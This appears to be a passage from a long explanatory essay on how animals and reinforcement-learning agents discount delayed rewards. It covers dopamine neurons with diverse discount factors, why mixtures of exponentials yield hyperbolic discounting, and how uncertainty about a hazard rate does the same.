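The reward size R cancels out of the ratio of the two values. A ratio of 2.25 means the reward is 2 steps away, and a ratio of about 58 means it is 10 steps away. Once the agent knows this delay, t, it can work out R from either value.

When several rewards may come at different times, the agent needs more discount factors. The value learned with discount factor γ is the sum of γ^t × E[r_t] over all future steps, where E[r_t] is the average reward expected t steps from now. Writing γ as exp(−s) turns this into

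V(s) = Σ exp(−st) × E[r_t]

which is a discrete form of the Laplace transform, a standard way of rewriting a function of time as a function of decay rates. Because the transform has an inverse, an agent that knew V for every discount rate could recover the expected reward at every future moment. An agent with a limited number of noisy values can recover it only roughly, especially for distant rewards. For example, a neuron with a γ of 0.56 per second keeps only 0.4% of the value of a reward 9.375 seconds away, so even a little noise hides it.

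Masset and colleagues tested what an artificial agent could do with this information. Their agent moved along a track of 15 states that contained one reward, whose size and position changed between episodes. In each episode, it learned the value of the first state by TD learning with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 per step. A small neural network turned these three values into an answer, and the researchers trained it over 2,000 episodes by rewarding correct answers. Agents with one discount factor also gave the network three values, so all agents had the same number of inputs. The researchers also varied the learning rate at random to keep the network from memorizing exact values.

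The agents faced four tasks:

- In the first, they had to report when the reward would come, whatever its size.
- In the second, they had to report the reward's hyperbolic value, R/(1 + 0.9t).
- In the third, they had to report the reward's timing before they had finished learning. Incomplete learning multiplies all three values by the same factor, so their ratios still depend only on t.
- In the fourth, they passed along the track once, with small random rewards in every state, and had to estimate the value they would have learned after many passes. A low γ filters out the noise beyond a nearby reward, but only a high γ can detect a distant one.

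Agents with several discount factors did better in all four tasks. In a related maze with two branching points, an agent with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99 chose correctly 94% of the time, compared with 77% for an agent with only 0.6 and 83% for one with only 0.99.

The network gave hyperbolic answers in the second task because the researchers rewarded it for them. This result shows that exponential TD values contain enough information to calculate a hyperbola, but not that an agent with several discount factors will discount hyperbolically without being trained to. The researchers could also have trained the network to report an exponential from the same values.

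The team then tried to decode reward timing from the mice's neurons, whose responses to the odor should reflect the discounted value of the coming water. They estimated each neuron's γ from half of the trials and applied an approximate inverse Laplace transform to responses from the other half. The decoded times closely matched the real delays, but not when the researchers shuffled the neurons' identities. For the three longer delays, but not the 0.6-second delay, decoding was more accurate than in a model that gave every neuron the average γ.

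Using separate trials guards against fitting noise, but both halves contained the same four odors. Decoding could also have worked if neurons responded differently to the odors for some other reason, as long as their responses looked roughly exponential. In a stricter later test, the researchers took each neuron's γ from a different task and used it to decode the odor responses. Decoding again beat shuffled data at the three longer delays.

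Sousa also decoded reward timing from 450 milliseconds of activity after the odor. The neurons also differed in how large a reward had to be before their firing rose above baseline, and Sousa combined both kinds of diversity to estimate the probability of each reward size at each delay. The decoding shows that the neurons' activity contains this information, but it is unknown whether other brain areas extract it, by an inverse Laplace transform or any other method.

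### Differences between striatal regions

Discounting also differs between the brain regions that receive dopamine. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Ali Mohebi and colleagues measured dopamine release with a fluorescent sensor in three parts of the rat striatum. Five rats heard tones that signaled a possible sugar pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the ventral striatum, the response to the 0.6-second tone was only slightly smaller than the response to an unannounced pellet, but in the dorsolateral striatum it was much smaller. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum with both exponential and hyperbolic fits.

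The sensor picks up dopamine from many fibers at once, so these results cannot show which curve single neurons follow. The fits also used unannounced pellets as the zero-delay point. If surprise inflated the response to those pellets more in the dorsolateral striatum than elsewhere, discounting there would look steeper than it is.

Another experiment in the same paper makes that explanation less likely. Rats poked their noses into a port for pellets while the chance of reward shifted between 10% and 90%. In all three regions, a pellet produced less dopamine when recent rewards had been frequent, as a prediction error should. But the stretch of past rewards that best explained the response was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum and longest in the ventral striatum. This is evidence about memory for past rewards rather than discounting of future ones, but the regions came in the same order.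 *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* gives similar examples from monkeys. One dopamine neuron in the ventromedial midbrain tracked a value that included later rewards, while one in the dorsolateral midbrain tracked only the immediate reward.

The regions might discount at different rates per second even if they all used the same γ, because they might divide up time differently. Mohebi and colleagues point out that activity in the dorsolateral striatum changes quickly, so a fixed discount at each change of state would apply more often there. With a γ of 0.9 per change, a reward one second away would retain 81% of its value in a region with two changes per second, and 35% in a region with ten.

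A regional gradient is unlikely to explain all the diversity between single neurons. Masset and colleagues recorded in one midbrain area, the ventral tegmental area, and found no significant relationship between a neuron's γ and its distance from the midline. But they sampled few neurons far from the midline, where the gradient might have been clearer.

### Dopamine ramps

In some tasks, dopamine activity rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward. TD learning has trouble explaining these dopamine ramps, because the animal can predict the whole approach and should have no prediction errors left. One proposal is that ramps signal value itself, which rises as the reward gets closer. Another is that they are prediction errors, and that different discount factors help explain them.

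The second proposal follows from the TD formula. As in the experiment by Campbell and colleagues, the error before the reward is dV/dt + (ln γ)V per second. Suppose value doubles every second, so that it is 0.125 three seconds before the reward and 0.5 one second before it. A neuron with a γ of 0.5 has no error, because its discounting cancels the rise. Between those two times, the error ramps up from 0.04 to 0.17 per second in a neuron with a γ of 0.7, and down from −0.06 to −0.26 in one with a γ of 0.3. If value does not rise exponentially, neurons with intermediate discount factors can ramp first one way and then the other.

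Masset and colleagues found all of these patterns in 90 dopamine neurons from 13 mice. Each mouse watched a virtual corridor move past at a constant speed and received water 7.35 seconds after the movement began. The mice could run, but running did not change the scene. Activity ramped upward on average, but individual slopes varied, with 53 neurons having a significant upward slope and 32 a significant downward one. A model with one shared value curve and a separate γ for each neuron reproduced this variety. Its discount factors averaged 0.42 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

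This fit provides less direct evidence about discounting than the odor experiment does, because the mice faced only one delay and the researchers had to infer the value curve from the same activity. The two experiments also call for different assumptions. If all neurons shared one value for each odor, changing a neuron's γ would scale its responses to all four odors by the same factor, so every neuron would show the same relative decline with delay. The odor results therefore require at least partly separate values. But if each neuron had fully learned its own value, and the mouse knew exactly when the water was due, no neuron would ramp.

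Masset and colleagues propose two ways to reconcile the results. Neurons might have separate values that mix slightly with a common one. Or the values might be fully separate, and the ramps might arise because the moving scene makes the mouse increasingly certain of when the water will arrive. A model of the second kind gave similar results, which suggests that the diversity in discount rates does not depend on one particular model. The recordings do not show which arrangement the brain uses.

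The researchers recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day. Neurons with a higher γ in one task tended to have a higher γ in the other (rank correlation 0.45). To allow for uncertainty in the fits, they also repeatedly paired random estimates for each neuron, which gave an average correlation of 0.34. They conclude that a neuron's discount factor, or at least its rank, is a property of the cell. The agreement is notable because the two estimates came from different kinds of activity, a brief response and a slow ramp.

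But a rank correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation in rank unexplained, and recordings from one day cannot show whether a neuron's γ is stable for weeks. Differences between mice could also contribute to the correlation. More than half of the neurons in the virtual corridor came from two animals. If one mouse's neurons all had higher discount factors in both tasks, pooling them with another mouse's would produce a correlation even without stable differences between cells within each mouse.

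### Discounting when rewards come more often

A neuron's γ can also change with the timing of rewards. At the end of each session, Sousa removed the odor for either the shortest or the longest delay. Removing the longest delay lowered the neurons' γ. The supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to −0.007, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Removing the shortest delay had no significant effect.

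Sousa explains the drop as efficient coding, the idea that a limited number of neurons should adjust to the signals they receive. If long delays no longer occur, neurons with high discount factors are wasted. Even a modest drop in the discount factor, from 0.9 to 0.8 per second, would shorten the time horizon from 9.5 seconds to 4.5. Sousa found lower discount factors when rewards had recently been frequent, though with a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. The ANCCR model also suggests that discounting should be steeper when rewards are frequent.

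These changes are inconsistent with each neuron having a permanently fixed γ. The neurons' γ values could still be correlated across tasks if they shift together and keep the same order.

*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* poses a larger challenge. Joseph Floeder and colleagues played mice an 8-second tone and gave them sugar water one second after it ended. In some sessions, the tone's pitch rose or fell steadily, which showed how close the reward was, and in others it stayed the same. The gap between a reward and the next tone averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped upward only when the gaps were short and the pitch changed.

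The ramps appeared on the first day with short gaps and a changing pitch, and disappeared on the first day after either condition changed. A second group of mice went through the conditions in a different order, with the same result. Even within a session with short gaps, ramps were weaker on trials that followed longer gaps. The mice licked at similar rates during the last 5 seconds of the tone in all conditions, so differences in licking do not explain the ramps. Nor does dopamine's recovery from its dip after a reward, which should also have produced ramps with short gaps and a steady pitch, but did not.

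The result held in a virtual corridor that nine mice had to run through. Ramps appeared when the gaps averaged 8 seconds but not when they averaged 62. The change took longer than it did with tones.

A fixed γ for each neuron does not obviously predict this. Short gaps bring later rewards closer, which raises the value of every moment in the tone. With a γ of 0.9 per second, later rewards add only about 20% to that value when rewards come every 17 seconds, and about 0.1% when they come every 64 seconds. In the simplest model, this multiplies the whole value curve by a constant, so a ramp would be slightly larger with short gaps but would not disappear with long ones.

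A TD model could explain the result with different discount factors only if dopamine neurons discounted less steeply when the gaps are short. Floeder and colleagues see no clear reason why they should, and Sousa's results suggest the opposite. If ramps instead signaled value, discounting would have to be steeper when gaps are short, which fits Sousa's results better. Under ANCCR, frequent rewards shorten memory, which makes the parts of the tone closest to the reward its most likely causes, so dopamine rises toward the end of the tone. ANCCR predicted the difference in ramps before the experiment, but it also predicted that dopamine would dip when the tone began after a short gap, whereas dopamine in the mice rose slightly.

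Floeder and colleagues did not design the experiment to choose between theories, and a TD model could still explain the result in other ways. For example, a mouse might track its progress through the tone more precisely when trials are closer together, which would change the shape of the value curve. The sensor also measured the combined release from many fibers, so a shift in the balance between neurons that ramp up and neurons that ramp down could have changed the signal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ramps alone are not a reliable measure of a neuron's γ than that neurons all discount at the same rate.

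### Licking and choice

Masset and colleagues also looked for a link between neural and behavioral discounting. They measured how quickly the mice licked in the 0.6 seconds after each odor, before any water could arrive, and fitted an exponential curve to the decline in licking at longer delays. The resulting discount factors did not correlate with those of the neurons. In the virtual corridor, changes in licking as the water got closer did not correlate with the neurons' discount factors either.

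This is only weak evidence that the neurons' discounting has no effect on behavior. If a mouse's licking depends on all its dopamine neurons together, any one neuron may predict it poorly. Licking also depends on when the mouse expects water, so a mouse that values late water highly may still have no reason to lick early.

Sousa found that on trials when mice began licking earlier, the reward time decoded from the whole population of neurons was also earlier. This suggests that the neurons' activity reflects when the mouse expects the reward, but it doesn't show how much the delay reduces the reward's value. Neither team's task offered the mice a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Measuring both the discount factors of many neurons and an indifference point in each mouse would show whether mice whose neurons have higher discount factors are also more willing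 to wait.

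## Can averaging many exponentials produce a hyperbola?

Averaging exponentials can produce an exact hyperbola if their discount rates have the right distribution. Suppose many discounters each value a reward at delay t by exp(−rt), and their rates r follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Low rates are then the most common, and the density at rate r is (1/k) exp(−r/k). The average discount function is

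D(t) = ∫ exp(−rt) × (1/k) exp(−r/k) dr

taken over all r from zero to infinity. The two exponentials multiply to exp(−r(t + 1/k)), which integrates to 1/(t + 1/k). Therefore

D(t) = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

The k of the hyperbola is the average of the individual rates. If the rates stand for possible levels of risk, the same integral describes an animal that is unsure how likely it is to lose a delayed reward.

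### Why the local rate falls

The average flattens for the same reason as the average curve of two rats with different rates: the steep discounters' values vanish first. If discounter i has rate rᵢ and weight wᵢ, the local discount rate of the average is

Σ wᵢ rᵢ exp(−rᵢt) / Σ wᵢ exp(−rᵢt)

This is the average of the rates, each weighted by the value it has left. As t grows, the average falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under the same weights, so it must fall whenever at least two rates differ. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) describes this as a known property of any mixture of different exponentials.

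*Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) gives an example with three equally likely discount rates, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 per unit of time. The local rate of the averaged exponentials starts at 0.02 and falls to 0.014 at a delay of 100 and about 0.0105 at 300. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1998 that the local rate of such an average can never fall below the lowest rate in it, which here is 0.01. The local rate of a true hyperbola keeps falling toward zero, so the average of a finite set of exponentials can approximate a hyperbola only over a limited range of delays.

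### Which curves are mixtures of exponentials

A gamma distribution of rates gives a wider family of curves. Its density is proportional to r^(m−1) exp(−r/θ), where the shape m controls how tightly the rates cluster and the scale θ stretches them. Tan, Wei and Zhou (2018), in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules*, give the result in a slightly different notation:

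D(t) = 1/(1 + θt)^m

With m = 1, the gamma distribution is the exponential distribution and the curve is the simple hyperbola. If m rises while the mean rate, mθ, stays the same, the rates cluster more tightly around it and the curve approaches a single exponential. The standard deviation of the rates is the mean divided by √m, so a simple hyperbola requires a standard deviation equal to the mean.

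The shape m also determines the result of the slope test. Setting the values of two rewards equal, as before, gives an indifference line with a slope of (A₂/A₁)^(1/m). For a choice between one pellet and three, the slope is 3 when m = 1, 1.73 when m = 2 and 1.12 when m = 10. If animals average over gamma-distributed rates, the slopes that Mazur and Biondi measured in pigeons and rats indicate how widely those rates are spread.

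Bernstein's theorem, from 1928, identifies every curve that a mixture can produce. As Tan and colleagues state it, a discount function is a weighted average of exponentials if and only if it is continuous, has derivatives of every order at all positive delays, and satisfies

(−1)ⁿ D⁽ⁿ⁾(t) ≥ 0

for every n, where D⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative. In words, value falls, the fall slows down, the slowing itself weakens, and so on without end. Most of the discount functions that economists use meet this condition, according to *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (2024). Tan and colleagues also include exp(−at^c) for every positive c, but that is correct only when c is at most 1. With c = 2, the curve starts flat and then bends downward, which no average of exponentials can do.

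*Decreasing Impatience* (2021) points out that a discount curve with a falling local rate is not necessarily a mixture of exponentials. Suppose an animal discounts at 0.2 per second for the first 5 seconds of a delay and at 0.1 per second after that. Its local rate falls, but its discount function can't be a mixture because it has a corner at 5 seconds, and mixtures are smooth.

The theorem also separates some accounts of animal choice by whether their discount curves are mixtures of exponentials. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, measured in whole time steps, is a mixture in which a fraction β of the discounters have a factor of γ and the rest have a factor of 0, meaning that the rest value only immediate rewards. The rate-maximizing curve that Sutlief and colleagues derived is not a mixture when the animal can earn reward elsewhere, because it reaches zero and then becomes negative, whereas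 an average of exponentials never falls below zero.

### Averaging across animals, trials and valuation units

Researchers could be averaging over several animals, or over one animal's trials if its discount rate changes between them. The brain could also average over many internal units, each with its own estimate of a reward's value. These possibilities make different predictions about choice.

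A discount curve averaged across animals can be misleading on its own. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that if members of a group discount exponentially but at different rates, their collective discount function must be biased toward the present. But averaging across animals cannot explain why individual pigeons reversed their preferences or why indifference lines had slopes above 1.

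Averaging across trials fails for a similar reason. An animal's discount rate might drift with hunger or attention. If it discounts exponentially on each trial, it takes the larger-later reward whenever

r < ln(A₂/A₁)/(D₂ − D₁)

Adding the same time to both delays leaves the right-hand side unchanged. As long as the discount rate varies in the same way in every condition, the animal will choose the larger reward equally often however far off the two rewards are. Its preference will not reverse, and its indifference line will have a slope of 1.

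Variation across trials can still distort measurements of amount or firing rate. If an animal's discount rate drifts slowly between sessions, its average indifference amount will be a mixture of exponentials, and so will a neuron's average response if its discount factor varies between trials. The exponential fits to single neurons by Masset and colleagues suggest that this variation was not large, but the exponentials fit only slightly better than hyperbolas did.

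Averaging across valuation units in one brain can produce reversals, because the brain can add up the units' values before the animal chooses. The earlier choice was between 2 units of food after 1 second and 4 units after 10 seconds. If the discount rates are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.2 per second, about 32% of the valuation units have a rate below 0.077 per second and assign a higher value to the larger reward, while the rest assign a higher value to the smaller one. Adding 20 seconds to both delays does not change which reward any valuation unit values more.

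The total does change, because it follows the same hyperbola as in the earlier example. The smaller reward has the higher total when both rewards are near, and the larger one does when both are far away. At long delays, the impatient majority assigns almost no value to either reward, so the patient minority determines which total is higher.

This works only if units with more value at stake have more influence. If each unit counted as one vote for the reward it values more, the smaller reward would win 68% to 32% at both distances. Rescaling each unit's values so that all units have equal influence would also prevent a reversal, because the ratio between a unit's two values does not depend on the added time. A brain could therefore contain the right distribution of discount rates and still choose like a single exponential discounter.

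### A model with many small learners

Kurth-Nelson and Redish built a model that adds values in this way. Their agent contains many small learners called micro-agents. Each has its own discount factor, its own value for every state, and its own belief about the current state of the world and how long it has lasted. Each micro-agent also computes its own reward prediction error and uses it to update only its own values.

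The researchers drew the discount factors evenly from the range between 0 and 1. This is the same as drawing rates from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 per time step, so the average discount function is

∫ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

with γ running from 0 to 1. For a different k, the density of γ must be (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). A k of 0.2 per step, for example, needs mostly high discount factors, with an average of 0.83.

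To choose an action, the agent adds up the values its learners expect from each option, counting every learner equally. It then picks each option with a probability proportional to its total. Kurth-Nelson and Redish call this a vote, but impatient learners have less influence at long delays because they contribute smaller values. The agent explores at random early in training, and the chance of exploring shrinks by 5% after each reward.

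The agent chose between two levers in a version of Mazur's adjusting-delay procedure. Its indifference points were the pairs of delays at which it chose both levers equally often over 300 trials. The slopes of the lines through these points matched the ratio of the rewards, as they would for an animal that discounts hyperbolically, and the intercepts were also close to the hyperbolic prediction. With 200 learners, a hyperbola accounted for 99.99% of the variance in the agent's discount curve, and a few dozen learners were enough for a close approximation.

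The learners must also keep their values separate while they learn. In another simulation, learners with different discount factors all updated one shared set of values. Like the agent that used the hyperbolic formula directly, this agent discounted exponentially when a wait was a chain of short states. Each step multiplied the shared value by the average discount factor, which was 0.5. A reward ten steps away therefore kept 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, of its value. With separate values it would have kept 1/11, or 9%.

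The value estimates may not need to be completely separate. Masset and colleagues simulated an agent whose three value estimates each included a 10% contribution from their common average. After training, the agent still reported a reward's hyperbolic value correctly 94% of the time.

Other distributions of discount factors gave other curves. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's agent discounted less steeply when they added more patient learners and more steeply when they added more impatient ones. A population would not discount hyperbolically if many of its learners discounted very quickly or very slowly but few fell in between. The simplest version of the model has two learners and produces a weighted sum of two exponentials, the curve that best fitted the behavior of Kane and colleagues' rats. Kurth-Nelson and Redish argue that brain imaging in people suggests intermediate discount factors as well.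 They also proposed that different dopamine neurons could serve different learners, years before recordings showed diverse discount factors.

### What the recorded neurons would predict

The mean and standard deviation of the discount factors that Masset and colleagues measured (0.56 and 0.21 per second) allow a rough estimate of how a mouse would discount if it averaged over such neurons equally. The table uses a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1, with that mean and standard deviation. Its parameters are a = 2.57 and b = 2.02, and the average value after a whole number of seconds t is

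D(t) = [a/(a + b)] × [(a + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(a + t − 1)/(a + b + t − 1)]

The other columns show a single exponential with γ = 0.56 per second and a hyperbola with k = 0.79 per second. The hyperbola also equals 0.56 at 1 second. The figures are illustrative calculations, not results that Masset and colleagues reported.

| Delay (s) | Single exponential | Average over the beta distribution | Hyperbola |
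|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.389 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.113 |
| 20 | <0.001 | 0.017 | 0.060 |

At 10 seconds, the average is about 17 times as high as the single exponential but less than half as high as the hyperbola. A gamma mixture with m = 2, which gives the curve 1/(1 + 0.336t)², stays within 0.001 of the average at every delay in the table.

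A mouse that discounted this way would have an indifference line with a slope of about 1.7 for a choice between one reward and three, while the simple hyperbola predicts a slope of 3. The usual summary, that neurons with different exponential discount rates add up to hyperbolic discounting, is therefore only roughly right for these neurons. The local discount rate of their average curve falls with delay, as a hyperbola's does, but the curve drops too steeply at long delays. A beta distribution would need a standard deviation of 0.27 to give the exact hyperbola in the table.

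Several assumptions affect these numbers:

- Every neuron counts equally. To turn the beta distribution into the exact hyperbola, neurons with discount factors of 0.1 or 0.95 would need about four and a half times the weight of a neuron at 0.56.
- The measured spread is real. Errors in estimating each neuron's discount factor make the neurons look more diverse than they are. If the true standard deviation were 0.15, the average at 10 seconds would be only 0.02.
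- The beta distribution has the right shape. Three equal groups of neurons with discount factors of 0.30, 0.56 and 0.82 have almost the same mean and standard deviation. Their average is similar at 10 seconds (0.047) but much lower at 20 seconds (0.006), because no neuron has a discount factor near 1.

The result also depends on which neurons are sampled. Sousa's sample, with an average discount factor of about 0.9, would imply much more patient choices. The calculation is most useful for showing that an observed spread of discount factors yields a specific prediction once the weights are fixed.

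### Diversity permits a hyperbola but does not require one

If the weights are not fixed, diverse neurons are compatible with almost any discount function, because together they carry information about how much reward to expect at each future moment. A 2023 version of the paper by Masset and colleagues explains that a brain could multiply each of those expected rewards by any weight it needed and add up the results:

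value = w₀E[r₀] + w₁E[r₁] + w₂E[r₂] + …

Within the limits set by noise, weighting rewards at delay t by 1/(1 + kt) would give a hyperbola, weighting them by 0.9^t would give an exponential, and weighting them equally up to some delay would give no discounting until that delay.

Combining even two exponentials can produce very different discount curves, depending on their weights. Suppose a brain combines values learned with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.9 per second. Equal weights give a curve that falls quickly and then slowly. Weights of 0 and 1 give a single exponential. Weights of −1 and 2 give 2 × 0.9^t − 0.6^t, which rises from 1 to 1.26 over the first 2 seconds, so the animal would prefer a reward in 2 seconds to the same reward now. Bernstein's theorem does not rule out that curve, because it applies only when no weight is negative.

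Hyperbolic discounting in an animal's choices is therefore weak evidence that the animal averages over diverse neurons. Finding such neurons is also weak evidence about how the animal will choose. In Harvard MCB's *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales*, Naoshige Uchida, one of the senior researchers on the mouse study, says only that the results "seem to support" the idea that a sum of exponentials produces hyperbolic discounting. Masset says the next question is how the brain uses these neurons in real decisions. Designers of artificial agents face the same question, because they must also choose how to combine values learned with several discount factors.

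### What would count against the account

The most direct test would change the balance between neurons with high and low discount factors and then measure choice, but no published experiment appears to have done this. Regina Carelli's team, whose work is described in PsyPost's *dopamine signals the value of delayed rewards*, found that rats released less dopamine after a cue for a large reward when the delay to the reward was longer. The team then used light to reproduce those patterns of release in other rats, which biased their later choices. This is evidence that dopamine release at the cue can influence choices about delay. But the experiment did not separate neurons by discount factor, so it cannot show whether the balance between them affects choice.

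Kurth-Nelson and Redish cite a less direct manipulation. Tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, changed people's discount rates and also which parts of the striatum were active. If tryptophan works by changing which learners take part in a decision, values learned under high serotonin might have to be relearned when serotonin returns to normal, because a different set of learners would be making the decisions. If serotonin instead affected patience directly, this relearning would not be necessary.

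The earlier example with three groups of neurons shows what a more selective experiment should find. The table gives the average discount function after halving one group's influence and rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

| Change | D(t) at 1 s | D(t) at 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.047 |
| Half the influence of the slow group (γ = 0.82) | 0.51 | 0.029 |
| Half the influence of the fast group (γ = 0.30) | 0.61 | 0.056 |

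Weakening the slow group should make the animal less patient, with a much larger effect at 10 seconds than at 1 second, while weakening the fast group should make it more patient. The account would be less plausible if both changes had the same effect on choice or if neither had any. Dopamine neurons are thought to signal errors rather than the values themselves, so silencing some of them should change choices gradually as the animal relearns, whereas silencing the cells that store the values should change choices at once.

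Researchers could also test the account without altering any neurons. They would measure the discount factors of many neurons in each animal, estimate the weights from its choices at some delays, and use those weights to predict the slope of its indifference line at other delays. If the weights had to change with every new pair of delays, averaging would describe the choices without explaining them.

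Dividing a wait into stages would test whether the brain keeps a separate set of values for each discount factor. An animal could wait 10 seconds with one constant tone, or with ten different one-second tones. If it keeps separate sets, it should discount both waits equally. If its neurons share one set, it should discount the ten-tone wait much more steeply, provided that it treats each tone as a new state. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe the existing evidence as unsettled.

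Testing very long delays could show whether there are only a few discount factors. If so, the local discount rate would stop falling once only the slowest-discounting units had any value left. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compare this to research on forgetting, where very large data sets showed that a sum of exponentials fitted memory decay better than the hyperbola psychologists once thought it followed. Discounting experiments would need similar precision at delays where little of the reward's value remains.

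## Can an uncertain risk of losing the reward produce a hyperbola?

An animal that waits for food may lose it to a competitor, or may have to flee before it can eat. This collection risk, as behavioral ecologists call it, should make even an animal that does not care when it eats value delayed food less. If the animal is also unsure how high the risk is, its discount function can be a hyperbola. The calculation is the same as for averaging exponentials with different rates, but here the rates are possibilities that one animal considers rather than properties of its neurons. An animal should revise these beliefs while it waits, which changes what the theory predicts about preference reversals.

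### A known hazard rate

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird that waits beside a bush for raspberries to ripen, while a flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. Let λ be the crows' hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that they arrive, given that they have not come yet. Divide a wait of length t into n short steps. The bird keeps its berries through one step with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, and through the whole wait with a probability of

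(1 − λt/n)ⁿ → exp(−λt)

as the steps get shorter. If the bird wants as much food as possible on average, this survival probability is its discount function. With λ = 0.1 per hour, berries due in 5 hours are worth 61% of their immediate value, and berries due in 10 hours are worth 37%.

A known, constant hazard rate therefore produces exponential discounting. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) adds that such a hazard does not, by itself, make choices inconsistent over time. The local discount rate equals the hazard rate at each delay, so a hazard known to fall with time would produce a falling discount rate. But Dasgupta and Maskin see no particular reason why hazards should fall in most natural settings.

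### An unknown hazard rate

John Kagel and colleagues suggested in 1986 that an animal might have to estimate the hazard rate, and should lower its estimate as it waits without losing the reward. Peter Sozou turned this idea into a formal model in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998). In this model, the hazard rate is constant but the animal does not know it. Its initial belief, or prior, is an exponential distribution with mean k:

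p(λ) = (1/k) exp(−λ/k)

Averaging the survival probability exp(−λt) over this prior gives D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), by the same integral as for mixed discount rates. Here k is the hazard rate the animal expects at the start. Fedus and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning corresponds to certainty about the hazard rate.

The local rate falls because a reward that has survived a long time was probably never at much risk. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) gives the example of a deal that is still alive after 80 months and is therefore likely to survive another 20. If k is 0.1 per month, a new deal has a 33% chance of surviving 20 months, while one that has already lasted 80 months has an 82% chance of lasting 20 more.

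*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates two assumptions in Sozou's account. The first is that the believed chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that a reward's value is its size multiplied by that chance, with no further reduction for a dislike of waiting. The account would fail if a subject's believed chance fell hyperbolically but much too slowly to explain how steeply that subject discounts.

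Uncertain hazard passes the slope test because its discount function is exactly the hyperbola that predicts those slopes. It can also explain why an animal takes the smaller reward in a session with short delays and the larger one in a session with long delays, but not why an animal would change its mind during a single wait.

### What an animal learns by waiting

Suppose an animal has waited s seconds and the reward is still available. By Bayes' rule, its new belief is proportional to the prior multiplied by the chance of surviving that long:

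exp(−λ/k) × exp(−λs) = exp(−λ(s + 1/k))

This is another exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/(s + 1/k) = k/(1 + ks). The expected hazard has fallen, and the discount function for a further wait of t is

D(s + t)/D(s) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t))

This curve is also a hyperbola, with k/(1 + ks) in place of k. When the animal compares two rewards due at fixed times, it divides both original values by the same number, D(s), so the ratio between them and the animal's preference never change.

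The table is for an animal with k = 0.2 per second that can have either 2 units of food 21 seconds after the start or 4 units 30 seconds after the start. The last two columns are for an animal that keeps using k = 0.2.

| Time waited (s) | Expected hazard after updating (per s) | 2 units, updating | 4 units, updating | 2 units, no updating | 4 units, no updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
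| 10 | 0.067 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 1.92 | 2.86 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The animal that updates always values the 4 units about 1.49 times as much as the 2 units, so it will not change its mind and has no reason to precommit. The animal that does not update reverses its preference within 20 seconds.

Said concludes that hyperbolic discounting may be rational. That is right about the curve, but not about people who would choose the later of two payments today and then, three months later, want the earlier one. To switch, they would have to ignore that neither payment had been lost in those three months.

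Dasgupta and Maskin instead claim that Sozou's model predicts that a decision maker becomes more determined to wait as time passes. The table does not support this for two rewards that face the same continuing hazard. When the animal first compared them, it already assumed that the 2 units would last 21 seconds, because its choice makes no difference if they disappear earlier. Learning that the rewards survived the first 20 seconds therefore does not change the comparison.

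An animal that treated its average estimate of the hazard as certain would grow more patient over time. It would discount exponentially at 0.2 per second at first and prefer the 2 units, but after 20 seconds it would discount at 0.04 per second and prefer the 4 units. An animal that updates correctly becomes more patient only toward new offers. If it still faces the same hazard after 20 seconds, it will prefer 4 units in 10 seconds to 2 units in 1 second, whereas a newly arrived animal would take the 2 units.

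### When reversals return

An animal might believe that each choice brings a new, unknown hazard. It would then begin every trial with k = 0.2, take the 2 units when the delays are 1 and 10 seconds, and take the 4 units when they are 21 and 30 seconds. Ainslie and Herrnstein measured this kind of reversal by comparing separate delay conditions.

A new hazard changes an animal's preference during a trial only if the animal did not expect it. If the animal in the table knew that a new hazard would begin at 20 seconds, the risk before then would affect both rewards equally, and it would prefer the 2 units from the start. Its preference reverses if it plans for one continuing hazard and then treats the lighting of the keys as the start of a new situation. Explaining why pigeons precommitted in Rachlin and Green's and Ainslie's experiments therefore requires something beyond uncertainty about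 the hazard, such as a failure to update.

Economists have shown how general this conclusion is. Omar Azfar extended Sozou's model in 1999 by adding an ordinary exponential preference for early reward, which gives

D(t) = exp(−ρt)/(1 + kt)

where ρ is the rate of that preference. This agent does not reverse its plans either, because the exponential part adds the same factor to the comparison at every moment.

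Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved a broader result about a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and may lose what remains, or die, at any moment. Whatever form the hazard takes, a person who updates by Bayes' rule will keep to their original plan if and only if their underlying time preference is exponential. The local discount rate an observer would measure is then the underlying rate ρ plus the hazard rate, so it falls with delay exactly when the hazard rate does.

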